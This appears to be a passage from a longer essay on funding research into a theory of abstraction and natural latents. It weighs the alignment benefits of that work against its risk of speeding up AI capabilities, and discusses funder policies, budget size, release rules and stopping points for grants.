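The survey's method applies to theory better than its result does. People can learn something from even a mediocre test of language models as soon as it exists, but a theory of abstraction could stall at a point where it helps only engineers. The respondents were also used to thinking about their question, and 25 of the 30 rated the independence of their views at four or five out of five. Far fewer people could say the same about natural latents, and Habryka had to arrange a long conversation with Wentworth just to understand the application.

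Another difference is that Cotra asked people to ignore other uses of the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was positive about her programme, still thought there was a 50% chance that she could do something better with her time. For theory, the possibility of better uses could easily be the most important objection. A poll about abstraction research would be cheap, but it should include a question about what else the money could fund and separate questions about theorems and algorithms, because people could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

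### What funders say about spillover now

The clearest recent statement is in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that help with forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. The funder says it seriously considered whether these projects might speed up capabilities, for example by producing useful training data or encouraging people to chase benchmark scores. It decided the net effect was more likely to be good because it planned to spend only $8–10 million, the projects would improve particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and the tools should make models more transparent and truthful. It also tried to define the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

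Research on a theory of abstraction does well by two of these standards. It costs much less than $8 million a year, and its main purpose is to make AI systems easier to understand. But a theory of what any learner should learn is about as fundamental as research on models can be. A funder who accepted Coefficient Giving's reasoning would have few reservations about funding work on a sharper translation theorem, which wouldn't directly improve any model, but should hesitate to fund work on an efficient search algorithm.

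Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. One was the theoretical study of why models generalise as they do and how their internal structure develops during training, which is close to the law of learning that Wentworth wants. The call set a higher bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and for conceptual work on AI risk, but didn't give spillover as the reason. Someone applying with a theory of abstraction might therefore have done better to describe it as a study of training than as a plan for alignment. Yet a law that predicts what networks will learn is among the results engineers could use most directly.

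The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves much more to individual judgement. A recommender who is worried about spillover can enter a lower value for an application. The fund publishes the total and the amount each group of recommenders suggested, but its announcement doesn't include their reasons. According to the *Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. He therefore cares about acceleration, but someone who wants to slow AI down could still think a few theorists are worth funding.

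The best evidence about the Long-Term Future Fund is Habryka's survey answers, which give one evaluator's views and may differ from the fund's rules. In 2026, he announced Lightcone Commons, a fund that expects to give about $20 million in its first year. It uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, with shorter applications and four rounds a year. His views on spillover may therefore matter more to theorists than they did in 2023.

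### Whether to fund it

One reason to fund the research is that few people do it. If the field has only three or four full-time researchers, another good one increases its effort by at least a quarter, for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Another reason is that there is no good public evidence that natural latents have improved anyone's models so far. And if the theory succeeded, it might let people find the concepts inside an AI and aim the AI at one of them, which would be worth far more than the research costs.

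Each of these points is reasonable, but a funder can go wrong by combining them. The theory speeds up capabilities only slightly today because it has no efficient algorithm. But the large gain requires a theory that works, and such a theory would speed up capabilities much more. In the invented example, full success is worth 4 points before counting acceleration and 2.2 points after, so a funder should use 2.2.

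Partial theories are a bigger problem. Funders of ambitious research often expect most grants to fail and hope that one success will make up for the rest. This works when failures cost only money, but a partial theory can do harm. If you funded 20 programmes like the invented one, you would expect one full success and four partial theories. The success would add 2.2 points and the partial theories would together subtract 1.6, cancelling nearly three quarters of the gain. If partial theories were so common that the average programme did harm, funding more programmes would do more harm.

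The best reason to refuse funding is that powerful AI may arrive before the theory can help with alignment. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 call that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce practical techniques, but thought there might still be enough time. The pace of AI research since then makes that harder to believe. A theory that arrives too late to help could still do harm, because engineers could try a new training objective within days, while alignment researchers would still have to learn how to read an AI's aims and then how to change them. If powerful AI arrives before they can do this, the theory will have had time to do most of its harm without doing much good.

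But AI agents may soon do much of the mathematics. A grant today could then be valuable for paying people to state the right problems and recognise a bad definition, as Habryka did with his oak tree example. That would favour funding a few experienced theorists now over training new ones who would be ready in three years.

The risk of speeding up AI capabilities currently seems a weak reason not to fund a theorist's salary. The published theorems are far from being usable in a training run, and research that finds the theory fails will have done little damage. Funders who decline should usually do so because they doubt the theory will work in time or have found something better to support.

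### How much to spend

Increasing a theorist's budget can raise the risks and benefits of the work by different proportions, depending on what the extra money buys. The first few hundred thousand dollars mostly pay for people to prove theorems. Several million would also pay for programmers and computers to turn the theorems into algorithms and try them on large networks. An outsider would otherwise have to do that work before the theory could speed up capabilities.

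Habryka's distinction between training runs below $1 million and a run of $5 million is a useful model, although he meant it for a different kind of project. His figures are also three years old, and training has become more efficient since, so the same money now buys a more capable system. A funder of abstraction research could approve salaries and small experiments in one decision, and require a new application for any experiment large enough to interest an AI company.

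The decision also depends on how much money is available elsewhere. The *Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety to rise from $400 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026. As funders work through the best projects, the next dollar does less good, so b falls and weaker projects become worth funding. Spillover then matters more, because funders with plenty of money will fund nearly anything that seems to do more good than harm, and misjudging which is larger will more often lead to a harmful grant. A funder with little money can reject a project that looks barely better than nothing without deciding whether it does net harm.

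One cautious funder can achieve less when others are willing to pay. If Tallinn would support Wentworth anyway, another donor's refusal would change neither the risk nor the benefit.

### Which part to support

The 2025 grants were for general support, so the researchers could work on whatever seemed most promising. A funder worried about spillover could instead pay for results that would help safety more directly. The translation guarantee is the obvious candidate. One grant could pay for extending it to learners who divide the world into different parts. Another could fund a test of whether the guarantee predicts which concepts appear in small networks, using hidden variables that a colleague has planted in the training data.

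A test of the natural abstraction hypothesis itself is also worth funding, because if it showed that different learners have quite different concepts of ordinary things, a funder could stop paying for theories that assume otherwise. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for such a test in 2021, but Jenner and colleagues reported that there still hadn't been a major one nearly two years later.

Favouring the safer parts reduces the project's benefit somewhat. Researchers still need a search algorithm to find the concepts that a translation guarantee covers, so a funder who never pays for one will avoid most of the spillover but also lose most of what makes the theory worth funding. It makes more sense to fund the algorithm only once the translation results are strong enough for safety researchers to use it immediately, which shortens the period when only engineers benefit.

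Restricted grants also stop researchers from changing direction. Wentworth described his work in 2025 as very exploratory, and a researcher doing such work may discover that they can't solve the safest-looking problem without solving the riskier one. They might then have to waste the grant or quietly relabel their work.

### Grant terms and what they cost

The least controversial grant term is to pay for checking. A funder could set aside a tenth of a $250,000 grant for an outside mathematician, or offer part of it as prizes for finding errors. Both a proof that Wentworth announced in 2022 and the 2025 proof about weaker and stronger natural latents turned out to be wrong, so the money would probably be useful. Checking also helps safety more than capabilities, since engineers can often correct a flawed theorem by experiment, as they did with LeJEPA. But it would leave $25,000 less for research,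 about five weeks of a one-year grant, and one more person would know about unpublished results.

A funder could also agree on release rules with the researchers before the work starts, when nobody yet has a result they want to publish. The agreement might let the researchers publish any theorem without asking, but require them to pause before releasing a method that lets a network do as well on a standard test with half the usual training data. Three named people would then have a month to decide by majority vote who could see the method, and would review the decision every three months.

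These rules are hard to enforce. Researchers who dislike them can get money from another funder, unless the main funders adopt similar rules. Even those who accept the rules may disagree later about whether a result has reached the threshold. The rules also require the funder to keep secrets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that its advisors, its affiliates and anyone it enlists may read their applications, and that it may share applications with other funders, though it also asks about applicants' preferences on sharing. This is normal for a grant-maker, but an applicant with a dangerous algorithm would have to describe it vaguely or reveal it to quite a few people.

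A funder's other obligations can require openness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it may ask some foreign companies for stricter commitments to open-source development to satisfy American charity law. This wouldn't affect Wentworth and Lorell, who received their 2025 grants through an American charity. But if a foreign company wanted to build a product from the theory, the funder might have to choose between a rule that keeps the code private and a commitment to release it.

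The last term is a stopping point, and the most useful one would be based on signs of a partial theory. Suppose that after a year, the researchers' method makes networks learn faster but can't identify the variables that a colleague planted in a small network. The funder should then pause the work, because it is helping capabilities without helping anyone read an AI's concepts. If the method does neither, a funder might allow another year, since there is little to misuse. A fixed publication deadline would be much worse, because it would push researchers to release whatever they had.

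Stopping points make exploratory work harder, since people who fear losing their income choose problems they know they can solve. Stopping the funding also can't undo a discovery that has already been made. When the money runs out, the person who understands the method best needs a new job, and the companies that would pay most for that knowledge are the ones building more capable AI. A funder who includes a stopping point should therefore promise several months of pay after it, on condition that the release rules still apply. For a researcher on $250,000 a year, six months would cost the funder $125,000 after they had decided not to continue the work.
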